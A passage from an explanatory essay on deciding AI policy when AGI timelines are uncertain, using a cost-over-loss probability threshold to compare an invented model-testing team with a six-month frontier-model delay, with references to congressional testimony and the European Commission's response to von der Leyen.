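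The European Commission eventually took a similar position. After more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her remark, a spokesperson said the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI for the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". Von der Leyen's argument for flexibility didn't depend on the date, since she had also said that 90% of the EU budget was allocated from the start and that nobody could predict the next flood or heatwave.

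### When the exact probability matters

A simple rule is to adopt a policy when the probability of the event is higher than the policy's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Both policies in the table are invented, and their benefits count only if AGI arrives within three years.

| | Government team to test new models | Six-month delay for every frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $30 billion |
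| Loss prevented if AGI arrives | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Probability needed | 1% | 15% |
| At the original 10% | Adopt | Reject |
| At 14%, from the likelihood ratio | Adopt | Reject |
| At 18%, from the weighted average | Adopt | Adopt |

The testing team is worth its cost on every estimate, so officials don't need to argue about the insider's date. In practice the threshold might be even lower, because the team would also find problems in systems well short of AGI. Toner made this argument for transparency rules, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which she thought would help with both present and future harms.

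David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who also testified, told Blumenthal that the date might not matter much. Harris worked on bias and election deepfakes, but had found that researchers who feared human extinction wanted almost the same policies as he did. One of those policies was licensing, which could be expensive and have other drawbacks that are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues note that compliance costs can favour large companies over start-ups, and that no one can count the inventions a rule prevents.

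The decision about the delay, however, depends on the choice of method. Present evidence is too weak to distinguish 14% from 18%, so an official shouldn't base the decision on either figure. They would do better to trace the original claim, or to look for a version of the policy that would do less harm if AGI doesn't come. For example, a legislature could now give a regulator the power to delay a model, but allow it to use that power only after a review finds that AI can complete projects lasting several weeks.

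The estimate of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the probability. If someone claims that the delay would prevent $10 trillion in damage instead of $200 billion, the probability needed to justify the delay falls from 15% to 0.3%, and almost any forecast will be high enough. Sarma and colleagues make the same objection to the argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much. They say that argument can justify almost any amount of spending.
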